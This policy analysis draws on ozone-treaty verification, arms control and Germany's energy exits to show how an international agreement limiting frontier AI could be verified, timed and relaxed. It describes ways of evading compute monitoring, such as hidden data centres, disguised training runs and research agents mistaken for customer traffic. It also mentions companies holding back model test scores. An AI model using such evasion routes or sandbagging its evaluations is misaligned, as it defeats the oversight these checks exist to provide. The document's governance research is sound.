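By 2010 the treaty had ended nearly all legal CFC production everywhere, and governments were reporting almost none of CFC-11. The gas stays in the air for about 50 years, so scientists can use the amount in the air to check those reports. The air held about 5.5 million tonnes of it in the mid-2010s, and nature removes about 2 per cent a year, or 110,000 tonnes. The rest is bookkeeping:

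emissions = amount nature removes − fall in the total

If the total falls by 55,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released the other 55,000. Scientists expected some emissions, because old foam and refrigerators leak for decades.

The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year. They considered whether demolished buildings or a change in air circulation could explain the rise, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas. Each year's extra emissions equalled only about 0.25% of the CFC-11 already in the air.

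Remote stations can measure a worldwide rise but cannot locate its source. To find the source, scientists used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which pick up plumes of polluted air when the wind blows from China. The team ran weather models to work out where each plume had come from, as Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the increase to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, and the worldwide increase was 11,000 to 17,000 tonnes.

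Eastern China accounts for between 40 and 65 per cent of the rise, and nobody has established where the rest came from. Few stations are close enough to other industrial regions to detect their plumes. The Conversation (2019) called for more stations so that scientists could spot the next violation sooner.

Investigators on the ground provided evidence that air measurements could not. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, went to China in 2018, soon after the first paper. Its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* reports widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by companies that make insulating foam. Chinese authorities closed some illegal production sites. In 2021 two research teams reported that world emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes a year, to roughly 52,000 tonnes in 2019, about the level before the rise. Emissions from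 eastern China had fallen back too.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Emissions begin to rise |
| May 2018 | Scientists report the rise |
| May 2019 | Scientists trace much of it to eastern China |
| 2019 | Emissions return to about their earlier level |
| February 2021 | Scientists report the fall |

Nobody announced the violation for about five years, and finding the main source took another year. At 13,000 tonnes a year, about 65,000 extra tonnes escaped in the first five years, and more remains in the foam made during that time. The ozone layer could withstand these emissions. EFCTC, a chemical industry trade body, estimated that they added about 1 per cent to the chlorine in the upper atmosphere and said they would not significantly affect the ozone layer's recovery. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist quoted by the Associated Press (2018), thought continued "rogue production"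 would threaten that recovery. Both could be right, because EFCTC was describing the harm at the time and Salawitch the harm if production continued.

China had accepted outside checks on its CFC factories. In 1999 the treaty's Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close them, on condition that auditors confirmed the cuts. But the auditors visited the factories that China had declared, and the later CFC emissions came from undeclared workshops.

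### A mismatch that nobody has closed

Scientists have had less success with HFC-23, the waste gas that factories once overproduced to earn climate credits. Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment has required countries to destroy it as far as practicable, and their reports imply that emissions have fallen to a low level. But air measurements show emissions of about 17,000 tonnes in 2019, the highest on record, and about 14,000 tonnes in 2023. The 2023 figure is roughly five times what countries had reported.

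The equipment for destroying HFC-23 works. Researchers released a harmless tracer gas beside a Dutch factory to help calculate the factory's emissions from air samples taken downwind, and found that it destroyed almost all of its HFC-23. Factories elsewhere may be running such equipment less than they report, or some emissions may come from unidentified sources. Eastern China emits much more than its reports imply, but this does not account for all of the gap.

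Scientists published evidence of the mismatch between reported and measured HFC-23 emissions in early 2020. The parties have still not resolved it, which shows that good measurement alone does not ensure compliance. China could end the public embarrassment over CFC-11 by shutting down a small illegal trade, but for HFC-23 it would have to challenge the reports of large, legal factories.

### Why the atmosphere was a good inspector

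CFC-11 leaked from a factory mixes into the air of the whole planet, where American, South Korean, Japanese and European laboratories can all measure it and check one another's results. They can do this without anyone's permission and without learning anything about the factory's customers or methods. A government can therefore rely on the measurements even if it distrusts its rival.

Nothing about AI works quite like this. Training a model releases heat and uses electricity, but so does every other use of a data centre. The closest match is the supply of chips, because few factories can make them and frontier AI needs a great many. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers computing power easier to monitor than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Inspectors could do bookkeeping much like that for CFC-11:

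missing chips = chips made − chips found − chips scrapped

Suppose the world's factories have made 20 million advanced chips. Inspectors find 19.6 million and see proof that owners scrapped 250,000, which leaves 150,000 missing. But if the factories' records were wrong by 1 per cent, the error would be 200,000 chips, more than the number missing. Inspectors then couldn't be sure that any chips were missing, just as leaks from old foam made it harder to tell how much new CFC-11 was being produced.

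Accurate counts at the factory matter most. One precedent is the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, under which American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Al Ramiah's group proposes a worldwide registry of chips and a record of each change of owner. The United States could probably assemble such records from its allies for chips made in Taiwan, but it would need inspectors at the factories for chips that China makes itself.

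### How many chips could a country hide?

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range shows how poor the records are. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a smuggling case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, which is perhaps 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

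Chip smuggling could wreck a deal that both governments wanted, Kokotajlo argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. If Beijing does not know where the smuggled chips are, it cannot show them to American inspectors, and Washington will suspect a secret project. He wants the United States to either enforce its export controls or repeal them. The ozone treaty's forgiving committee suggests another measure, an amnesty for chips that owners declare by a set date, since a Chinese company that expects to lose its smuggled chips or see its managers jailed will not declare them.

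Plan A's planners think that about 99 per cent of the computing power useful for AI progress sits in large data centres, which are hard to hide. But in an estimate quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, they say a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving Washington clear evidence. The range covers 80 per cent of the outcomes they consider likely, and the median is the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

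That is a small share, but it is still a large machine. At half speed it could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the most that the MIRI agreement would allow, in about 22 minutes, and one a thousand times larger in about 15 days. Kokotajlo replies that the hidden project would still be racing against open ones with perhaps a hundred times its resources. He adds that anyone who fears such a project could reach superintelligence within two years should expect the big companies to get there within months if nobody restrains them.

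This argument is convincing for Plan A, under which the open projects keep improving, but weaker for the MIRI agreement, which would stop them. A hidden project would then have no competitors, so the same missing 1 per cent would matter far more. Scher's group would use more methods to find it, including chip sales records, electricity monitoring, intelligence services, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites.

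Electricity use would help find the largest hidden sites. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and cooling, so 1.5 million of them would need about two gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. Newer chips do the same work with much less power. In a scenario from Kokotajlo's team, China builds its secret site under a hydroelectric station, where the power never reaches the public grid. A government could also split the chips among many ordinary-looking buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that hidden data centres may be hard to detect and favours tracking the chips.

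No number of clean inspections can prove that nothing is hidden, whereas finding one secret site is enough to prove concealment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats this imbalance as one of the main difficulties, though it concludes that checks on AI may be workable.

### What inspectors could do inside a data centre

Counting chips needs no new technology. Inspectors could visit the declared sites, compare serial numbers with the maker's records and install cameras to make sure that no chips leave. They could check a random sample of servers instead of every one. A site with a million chips, eight to a server, has 125,000 servers. If 1 per cent of the servers were missing, checking 460 at random would give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, and two inspectors could do that in a day or so.

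Confirming where the chips are doesn't establish what they are being used for. The crudest solution is to switch them off. Kokotajlo says the two governments could do this today by sending people to touch the chips and confirm that they are cold. But every customer would lose service, so most plans rely on showing that a machine only runs finished models.

Inspectors could limit the speed of the connections between racks of servers, which would slow large training runs but still let chips answer customers. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange huge updates to its settings, while a chip that answers customers sends out little more than text. At 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update for a model with a trillion settings, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours. Normal training does this every few seconds. Engineers can avoid some of the delay by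 compressing the updates and exchanging them less often. They have already trained a model with 72 billion settings this way, though on far fewer machines than a frontier model needs.

**Re-running samples.** Devices on the cables would record the data entering and leaving the servers. A separate machine would repeat a random sample of the work using the approved model and check that its answers match the recorded ones. If it repeated one computation in a thousand, a company that passed off 5,000 training computations as customers' requests would have a 0.7 per cent chance of escaping detection. This should be a strong check, provided that the re-run cannot be disguised training.

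A company might slowly build a new model on a single rack. Inspectors could prevent this by regularly erasing the machines and reloading only approved models. But in an early test, wiping one rack took about a day and left more than 100 terabytes untouched, which is far too slow and incomplete.

Engineers are building these tools but have not proved them at scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes a trial of recording and re-running on one rack of Nvidia servers. Amodo sells this kind of engineering, so it has an incentive to be optimistic. The post also describes a testbed at another firm, Lucid Computing, which should be more informative than a demonstration because a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

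Kokotajlo estimates that developing and making the first equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that the equipment would then add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre, or $50 million to $500 million for a $50 billion site. A crash programme would need 6 to 18 months to get the system working. These figures are planners' guesses about equipment that mostly does not exist, but even ten times the cost would be small beside what the companies spend. The time is the greater problem, because a government that started only when it needed the checks would have to leave machines idle or unchecked for a year.

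Even a perfect check of this kind would not identify AI agents that look for better training methods, because such an agent is a finished model answering requests, and its traffic on the cables looks like any other customer's. Amodo suggests checking which model a company uses for its own AI research, which would support a rule such as the nine-month lag. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* likewise suggests that checking totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the share of chips used for training, will not be enough.

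| Check | What it can show | Readiness | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounts | How many chips are missing | Possible from makers' records | Smuggling; a country's own factories |
| Counting on site | Declared chips are present, or off | Could start at once | Undeclared sites |
| Power and heat | Large hidden sites | Possible now | Sites beside power stations; many small sites |
| Cable limits | Chips cannot train together quickly | Needs refitting | Compressed updates |
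| Re-running samples | Answers came from an approved model | Trials on single racks | Research that looks like customer work |
| Staff interviews | Hidden projects and their purpose | Could start at once | Small, loyal or automated teams |

### Asking the staff

People know things that inspectors cannot learn from cables and chip counts, such as what an experiment was for. Inspectors could interview researchers in private, and governments could protect and reward anyone who reports a violation.

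Relying on insiders to talk works best on a large project. If each of 500 people has a 0.5 per cent chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 92 per cent. If fear or loyalty cuts each person's chance to 0.02 per cent, the chance that at least one talks falls to about 10 per cent.

The Soviet dictatorship joined the treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s, then secretly built the world's largest biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, but they learned how large the programme was only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The treaty had no inspections, so nobody could formally question the staff. Still, a state that kept that many people quiet for so long could presumably do the same with a few hundred engineers.

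AI may also reduce the number of witnesses, because the more of a company's research its AI agents do, the fewer people need to know about a secret project. Inspectors could read the agents' records instead, but only on machines they already know about.

### What leaves no trace

Research ideas are the hardest thing to check. A researcher could find a way to train a model with a third of the computing power without breaking a seal or using extra electricity, and could leave the building with the method memorized. Researchers often test such ideas on small models first. A laboratory could do this on fewer than 16 H100s, the number that Scher's group would let anyone keep unmonitored, and then use the best results in one short, illegal run.

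Small machines also become more dangerous as chips and algorithms improve, and anyone could hide a few of them. The foam workshops in Shandong, by contrast, could not have made the same foam with a thousandth of the gas.

Inspectors could look for indirect evidence by testing new public models for unexplained gains, watching for leading researchers who stop publishing, and asking staff about methods. These checks would not reveal a discovery that a government kept for its own use. An agreement on AI can therefore offer good assurance about large training runs, at least for some years, but much weaker assurance about research.

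Detection would also have to be far quicker than it was for CFC-11, because better algorithms would let a hidden project do more each year with the same chips. Kokotajlo considers even monthly visits too slow, since a company could misbehave as soon as the inspectors left. Plan A would instead publish research data centres' activity as it happens, so that rival companies and foreign governments could watch.

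### Inspection and secrets

Atmospheric measurements revealed only the violation. An inspector in a data centre might also see the model's settings, the company's training methods, customers' private messages or military work. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this problem is why arms control is so rare. As Gan (2026) summarises their argument in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the openness that would prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection can catch cheating and still be safe, and for some weapons there may be no such level. Gan's own model, in which the cost of monitoring limits how long a pause can last, includes only money and equipment, not the security risk.

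The fear that inspections will be used for spying is reasonable. In the 1990s Iraq complained that the United Nations inspectors looking for its banned weapons were spies. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

Negotiators have sometimes agreed on inspections that check compliance without exposing secrets. American and Russian inspectors used to count the warheads on each other's missiles while the warheads were covered, which showed the number but not the design. For AI, the equivalent would be a device that reports only whether a company has broken a rule. Kokotajlo describes a version where the inspecting country's AI examines everything inside the other country's data centre, answers yes or no, and is then destroyed along with the machine it ran on. Nobody has built this yet.

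A slow connection protects a model much better than an idea. Over a cable carrying 1,000 bits a second, copying a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 250 years, but sending a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. A device of this kind would therefore have to send almost nothing, and both countries would have to trust the hardware.

Plan A avoids much of the problem by making companies publish their research, while customers' conversations stay private. Publication would give American methods to China, but Kokotajlo replies that Chinese intelligence services are probably getting them already because the companies' security is poor. If so, inspection would for now give China little that it doesn't already have, though it would give away more if the companies improved their security.

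Publication does not help with military data centres, which neither government would open to the other. The parties could exempt a fixed number of chips for military use and have inspectors count them as they enter. But exempting even 1 per cent of chips would create a stock about as large as the secret one that Plan A's checks are meant to prevent.

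## Setting the timetable, the reviews and the exit

Inspectors can check a party only against a limit that applies on a known date, so an agreement needs a timetable. It also needs rules for changing the timetable when the evidence changes, and terms for leaving. The parties to the ozone treaty were unusually good at changing their timetable. German governments have been much less steady with their timetables for nuclear and coal power. For frontier AI, a review that arrives a year late could be useless.

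### How the ozone schedule got faster

The 1987 text required little of richer countries at first. They had to hold their CFC consumption at its 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 20 per cent below that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent below from July 1998. In London in June 1990 the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a full phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in November 1992 they brought the phase-out forward to 1996. The table gives the percentage of 1986 consumption that each schedule allowed.

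| From | 1987 schedule | 1990 schedule | 1992 schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1994 | 80 | 80 | 25 |
| January 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| January 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| January 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| July 1998 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| January 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

From 1994 through 1999, the 1987 schedule would have let a country use a total of 4.35 times its 1986 consumption. The 1990 schedule reduced that total to 2.25 times, and the 1992 schedule to 0.5 times.

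The parties could move this fast because they had agreed in advance how to change the limits. Article 6 of the treaty requires them to review the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to appoint expert panels at least a year before each review. Any party can then propose a change, which the Secretariat circulates six months before the meeting. If the parties can't reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds majority. Under the 1987 rules, that majority had to account for at least half of total consumption. Under a later amendment, it must instead include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The change binds every party, including any that opposed it, six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it.

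The panels gave governments a reason to speed up and some confidence that they could. In 1991 the scientific panel reported that ozone loss over the middle latitudes now extended into spring and summer, when more people are outdoors. The technology panel, which included engineers from companies that used CFCs, reported that industry could end nearly all CFC use by the mid-1990s. Those engineers knew the factories, and many of their employers gained from finding a cheaper process. A similar panel for AI would need experts from the companies under the limit, who would know the most but would often gain from a looser limit. It should therefore also include people from companies that buy AI and from outside laboratories.

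The adjustment rule covers only chemicals already on the treaty's list. Adding a new one takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The HFC limits were added by an amendment that 23 parties have still not ratified after ten years, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat. The drafters of an AI agreement could avoid this delay by listing every quantity they might later want to control, such as the compute a company spends on running models for its own research, and setting some of the first limits too high to constrain anyone. The parties could then tighten those limits by adjustment, without an amendment.

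### Exemptions and how growers stretched them

A fixed end date needs a way to handle uses that nobody can yet replace. For CFCs, the parties agreed in 1992 to exempt a use only if it had no feasible alternative and was either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. Applicants also had to show that recycled or stockpiled gas could not meet the need. The technology panel examined each request, and the parties approved quantities for particular years. Most of the exempted CFC went into asthma inhalers, and American patients could still buy some CFC inhalers until the end of 2013, almost eighteen years after the general deadline. The exempted amounts were small and shrank as drug companies introduced replacements.

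The market-disruption test for methyl bromide, a soil steriliser, was looser. Richer countries had to cut their use to 30 per cent of the 1991 level in 2003 and to zero in 2005. But the parties granted the United States exemptions for 2005 worth about 37 per cent of its 1991 use, so it could use more after the deadline than just before it. The parties had to hold a special meeting in 2004 to settle the dispute over exemptions. They limited new production for the exempted American uses to 30 per cent of the 1991 level, with the rest coming from stocks. The exemptions then shrank each year, but American strawberry growers kept theirs until 2016.

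Both tests covered whether alternatives existed, but they differed in what else an applicant had to prove. Almost any producer can show that a ban would disrupt its market. An AI exemption for "economic competitiveness" would have the same flaw, since every frontier company could claim it. Exemptions for defined purposes such as drug discovery would be safer, particularly if they lapsed each year and counted towards a total that the parties reduced on a schedule. Without that total, a regulator judging each request separately might approve many reasonable ones that together undo the limit.

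### Germany's nuclear exit

In June 2000 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed a nuclear exit with Germany's large utilities. Each reactor could produce a fixed amount of additional electricity, based on a working life of about 32 years, and companies could transfer allowances from older reactors to newer ones. Parliament put the agreement into law in 2002, but the conservative opposition never accepted it. After the conservatives returned to power, Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the seven oldest reactors by eight years and the other ten by fourteen, and parliament approved the change in October 2010.

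The Fukushima accident came less than five months later. The government ordered the oldest reactors to stop within days, and by that summer parliament had ended eight licences and set closing dates for the other nine, the last in 2022. Ministers later let the final three run until April 2023 because of the gas crisis.

The companies sued, and the litigation lasted a decade:

- In 2013 the courts found that the state of Hesse had acted unlawfully in ordering RWE's Biblis plant to stop after Fukushima.
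- In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the 2011 exit. It required compensation for electricity that RWE and the Swedish state company Vattenfall could no longer produce under their 2002 allowances, and for investments that companies made between October 2010 and March 2011 because they relied on the extension. It did not require payment for the extra years themselves.
- In 2020 the same court ruled that a compensation law from 2018 had never taken effect and was inadequate anyway.

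Vattenfall had also claimed about €4.7 billion before an international tribunal in Washington. In March 2021 the government settled every case for about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million.

In the 2016 ruling, the court accepted that a government can change its mind about safety, but not at the expense of a company that spent money because the government had just told it to expect more time. If regulators raised an AI limit and then lowered it again, a company that had built a $50 billion data centre in between could make a similar claim. The agreement should state that any increase is provisional and that companies that spend money in reliance on it have no right to compensation. Companies would then invest more cautiously after each increase, which would make the increase easier to reverse.

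The utilities also had reason to expect a reversal in 2010, because the opposition had promised one. Anyone who thinks a limit will not outlast the next election has little reason to prepare for it. The 2011 law lasted longer mainly because, after Fukushima, nearly every party in parliament voted for it.

### The coal exit, ahead of schedule and short of reviews

Germany's 2020 coal law sets a falling ceiling on capacity until coal power ends, by 2038 at the latest. Each September the regulator compares the capacity still in the market with the ceiling for the year a closure order would take effect, 30 months later. If capacity is too high, it orders the oldest plants to stop burning coal, without compensation. Bundesnetzagentur's *Coal phaseout* (2026) reports that in September 2026 enough plants had already left to meet the ceiling for 2029. This was the third year the regulator needed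 no orders. In 2025, hard coal capacity was 854 megawatts below the 8,677 allowed for 2028, according to Energy Chronicle's *No coal-fired power ban necessary for 2028 either* (2025).

Market forces account for much of the progress in Germany's coal exit. Clean Energy Wire's *Driven by markets, Germany's coal exit remains on track amid energy crisis* cites estimates from the utility EnBW that hard coal power costs 17.3 to 29.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 4.3 to 9.2 cents for new onshore wind. Capacity figures also overstate the progress. By the end of 2025 Germany had retired more than 14 gigawatts of coal plant, about a third of the total when the exit was agreed, but coal's share of electricity had fallen only from 23.3 per cent in 2020 to 20.4 per cent.

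The reviews have gone much worse. The law requires the government to assess how the exit affects supply, prices, emissions and the mining regions. Ministers cancelled the earlier reports because of the energy crisis and the collapse of the previous government. The first report they didn't cancel was due on 15 August 2026, but the economy ministry postponed it to 2027. The ministry wanted to include the results of auctions for new gas-fired power stations, which it said would make the analysis more realistic (Collins and Wettengel, 2026, *German regulator says no new coal operation bans needed as plants exit market*).

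That reason is sensible, because whether the coal plants can close depends on the gas plants. But the delay does the most harm in the Rhineland, where the government and RWE agreed in 2022 to end lignite power by March 2030. Their agreement provided for a check by 2026 on whether that date was safe, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Germany may continue to run some coal plants* (2026), so the evidence will apparently arrive too late for the decision it was meant to inform.

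The 2030 coal exit is in doubt because the replacement gas plants are late. The industry allows about five years from an auction to a working gas plant, and after repeated delays the first auction ended only in early November 2026. The winning plants must start by 2031, a year after coal is supposed to stop. *NRW state premier casts doubt on 2030 coal exit in Rhineland* (Amelang, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Hendrik Wüst, the state's premier, now says that whether and for how long coal runs after 2030 must depend on supply needs. Gas has also become scarcer and more expensive since the US-Israeli war on Iran. The far-right Alternative for Germany, which wants to reverse the exit, leads national polls. RWE says it still intends to stop in 2030, provided that enough backup capacity exists.

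The signals conflict at the national level too. *Německá vláda plánuje dřívější odklon od uhlí* (Moravanský, 2026) reports that in September the cabinet adopted a plan under which coal power could end as early as 2035. Two months later ministers were drafting a law to keep coal plants on standby.

The 2022 agreement lets the government hold RWE's last three units in reserve until the end of 2033. When asked, the state's economy ministry did not say whether a plant in reserve would count as closed. Germany already keeps many coal plants in reserve to stabilise the grid. Bundesnetzagentur's *Electricity grid reserve capacity requirements confirmed* (2026) puts the need for reserve plants of all kinds at 7,407 megawatts for the coming winter, up from 6,493 the winter before. An AI agreement would need to settle whether idle chips, which a company could restart faster than a power station, count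 as shut down.

The draft standby law is a better model for loosening a limit. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany plans to ready coal and oil power plants for gas emergency* (2026), it would cover a defined group of plants, including those due to close in 2026 and 2027, which could run only if the government formally declared a gas shortage. The rules would expire on 31 March 2028. Germany did something similar after Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, when more than a dozen plants returned to the market under a permission that expired as planned in March 2024.

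### Why a pause on AI has a clock

If a German review is a year late, some coal plants may run for a few more winters. But in Gan's model of an agreement between two AI powers, a pause on AI could tolerate little delay because it becomes harder to sustain each month, even if both sides obey it.

In the model, the leading country starts six months ahead of the follower. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If both countries pause their research, the gap between their best models stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Each country's compute doubles every six months, but because extra compute brings diminishing returns, its potential research speed doubles only about once a year. The later the follower secretly resumes, the more chips it has and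 the less time it needs to reach the leader's frozen level. That time is the leader's response window.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring | Can cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | No |

The last two columns come from a game in which each country gets 2.5 points if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out without a timely response, and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out and is caught in time also ends up racing. If the chance of being caught in time is *p*, breaking out is worth

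1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*) = 3.2 − 2.2*p*

This equals the 2.5 points from cooperating when *p* is about 32 per cent, so inspectors need at least that chance of catching a breakout within the window. As the window shrinks, keeping the same chance takes closer monitoring, which costs more. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 points on monitoring, because that is its gain from pausing instead of racing. In the example, the cost reaches 1.5 points 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for monitoring.

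The date moves a great deal with the inputs:

- If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, no agreement can start.
- If a country needs one month to restart its own programme after an alarm, the date falls to month 14.8. With two months it falls to 10.9.
- If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the date is also 10.9.
- If both countries also commit to equal safety research and inspectors can confirm it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5.
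- A follower with as much compute as the leader, though still six months behind in capability, would catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement could start at the basic monitoring cost, but one could at half that cost.

Most of these inputs are assumptions. Gan says no evidence guides the values that governments place on survival and strategic control, which produce the points. The monitoring cost is also invented. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time follow the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the share of progress that comes from copying is calculated from those figures, not measured. Gan also holds the follower's window for responding to a breakout by the leader at 12 months. If that window shrinks too, the date can fall to month 12.4. The model also assumes that being overtaken at the paused level is a serious loss, although in its main example the leader would still finish first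 after the pause.

Month 18.9 is therefore an illustration, but the direction of the result is more reliable. A breakout gets faster as long as both sides keep adding chips. An agreement that also limited new chips would slow this trend, though secret improvements in algorithms could still make a breakout faster.

The example probably understates the cost of deterrence. With a 32 per cent chance of being caught, a country that broke out would still succeed about two times in three. A government that wanted a 90 per cent chance of catching a breakout would have to spend about 5.2 points on monitoring at the start, more than three times what either country would pay. Monitoring would have to become much cheaper before either country would pay for that.

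In another of Gan's variations, a pause may also fail early. Because racing carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe there, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a leader that caught a rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race. The rival would know this, so the threat to restart would not deter it. Cooperation becomes possible only after about six months of safety research has made racing less dangerous, and it ends at month 10.4.

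The ozone treaty's four-year reviews would be too infrequent here. After two years of a pause, the window for responding to a violation is 5.74 months. If inspectors took three months to confirm one and engineers took two to restart, ministers would have about three weeks to decide what to do. Reviews should be several months apart at first and become more frequent, and the two governments should settle their responses beforehand.

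### Conditions for raising the limit and terms for leaving

A good ending for an AI agreement is one in which the danger has fallen enough to raise the limit. A relaxation condition is the test that decides when that has happened. In a survey of arms-control and environmental treaties, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found none that specified when its job would be done. Most only set out how a party could leave. Finke then graded possible conditions for a cap on training compute:

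| Condition | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Leaves states free to act | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

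Making the exit depend on progress in safety would track the risk best, but it has hardly any precedent, and experts disagree about what progress would be enough. They might ask for mathematical proofs that a model is safe, for evidence that hired testers tried and failed to make it produce harmful output, or for a full account of the concepts behind its answers. An absence of incidents is easy to check, but it is weak evidence about stronger models that have not yet been trained, and anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose.

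Finke therefore recommends a five-year cap that would start at once, before the parties had agreed on the conditions for relaxing it. A new organisation would write those conditions while the cap was in force, and they would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. Governments also dealt with ozone in stages. In 1985 they signed a convention that committed them mainly to research, and two years later they agreed on cuts. Finke would impose the restriction first because AI moves faster.

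Five years is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. The two proposals differ because a compute cap, unlike a pause, lets AI keep improving through better algorithms, but Finke's parties would also keep adding chips. A bigger problem is that the cap ends unless the parties extend it. A government that wanted it to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension, and companies that expected this would spend the last year preparing to race. The ozone limits, by contrast, stay in force until the parties change them. A safer default would continue the cap at its current level while talks went on, although fewer governments might sign on those terms.

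Finke would also let a party withdraw after extraordinary events, on four months' notice. The main worry is a country outside the agreement that suddenly gets enough chips to match the leaders. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the parties would have time to respond before the newcomer finished building. Most of the 86 treaties in an earlier study that Finke cites require more than four months' notice. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave the clause out.

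No party has ever left the ozone treaty, but countries have invoked the withdrawal clauses of arms control treaties. Japan gave the required two years' notice under the Washington Naval Treaty in 1934, and the limits on warships ended for everyone in 1936. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after six months' notice, citing threats that had not existed when it signed. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but suspended the decision just before the notice ran out. When it declared its withdrawal in 2003, it claimed that it had already served nearly all of its notice, and many governments still do not accept the withdrawal.

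Open withdrawal should worry the other parties less than a secret breakout. Two years into Gan's pause, a follower that gave four months' notice and obeyed the limit during that time would leave its rival nearly nine months to respond. But a notice rule could also delay a government that had just caught another party cheating. In Gan's example, cooperation requires a window of 6.89 months plus any delay in responding. If the government had to wait four months, the required window would rise to 10.89 months, and the actual window would be shorter than that from about four months into the pause. General treaty law lets a party suspend a treaty after a serious breach, but the party must normally give three months' notice unless the case is especially urgent. An AI agreement should state that a party may resume development as soon as inspectors confirm a breach, and that the notice period applies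 only to withdrawals that involve no breach.

### Calendar, capability or risk

The ozone treaty is the strongest precedent for a timetable of fixed dates. Manufacturers knew when their product would become illegal, and the treaty's parties adjusted the dates as expert panels reviewed new evidence. American regulators phased lead out of petrol in much the same way. Fixed dates work well when an industry needs time to prepare and the harm from each unit stays constant. In AI, they suit tasks such as registering chips, admitting auditors, holding reviews and ending temporary exceptions. They suit a cap on FLOP less well, because better algorithms make each FLOP more capable, and nobody can predict how fast they will improve.

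A capability trigger tightens the limit when models reach a stated level on agreed tests. The best precedent is in fisheries, where Alaska's managers must close the main pollock fishery if scientists estimate that the spawning stock has fallen below a fifth of its unfished size. The rule works because officials decide on the response before a bad year comes, since the fishing industry would lobby hardest then. The German standby rules are a precedent for a trigger that relaxes a limit, because a formal declaration of a gas shortage is hard to dispute later.

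A trigger based on model tests is easier to evade than one based on pollock counts, because a company can hold back a model's scores or stop just short of the threshold. Testing also takes time. If tests happen every six months and progress is fast, a company could pass the threshold soon after one test and train a much stronger model before the next. The trigger should therefore sit well below the dangerous level, and a company that expects to cross it should have to report this before training.

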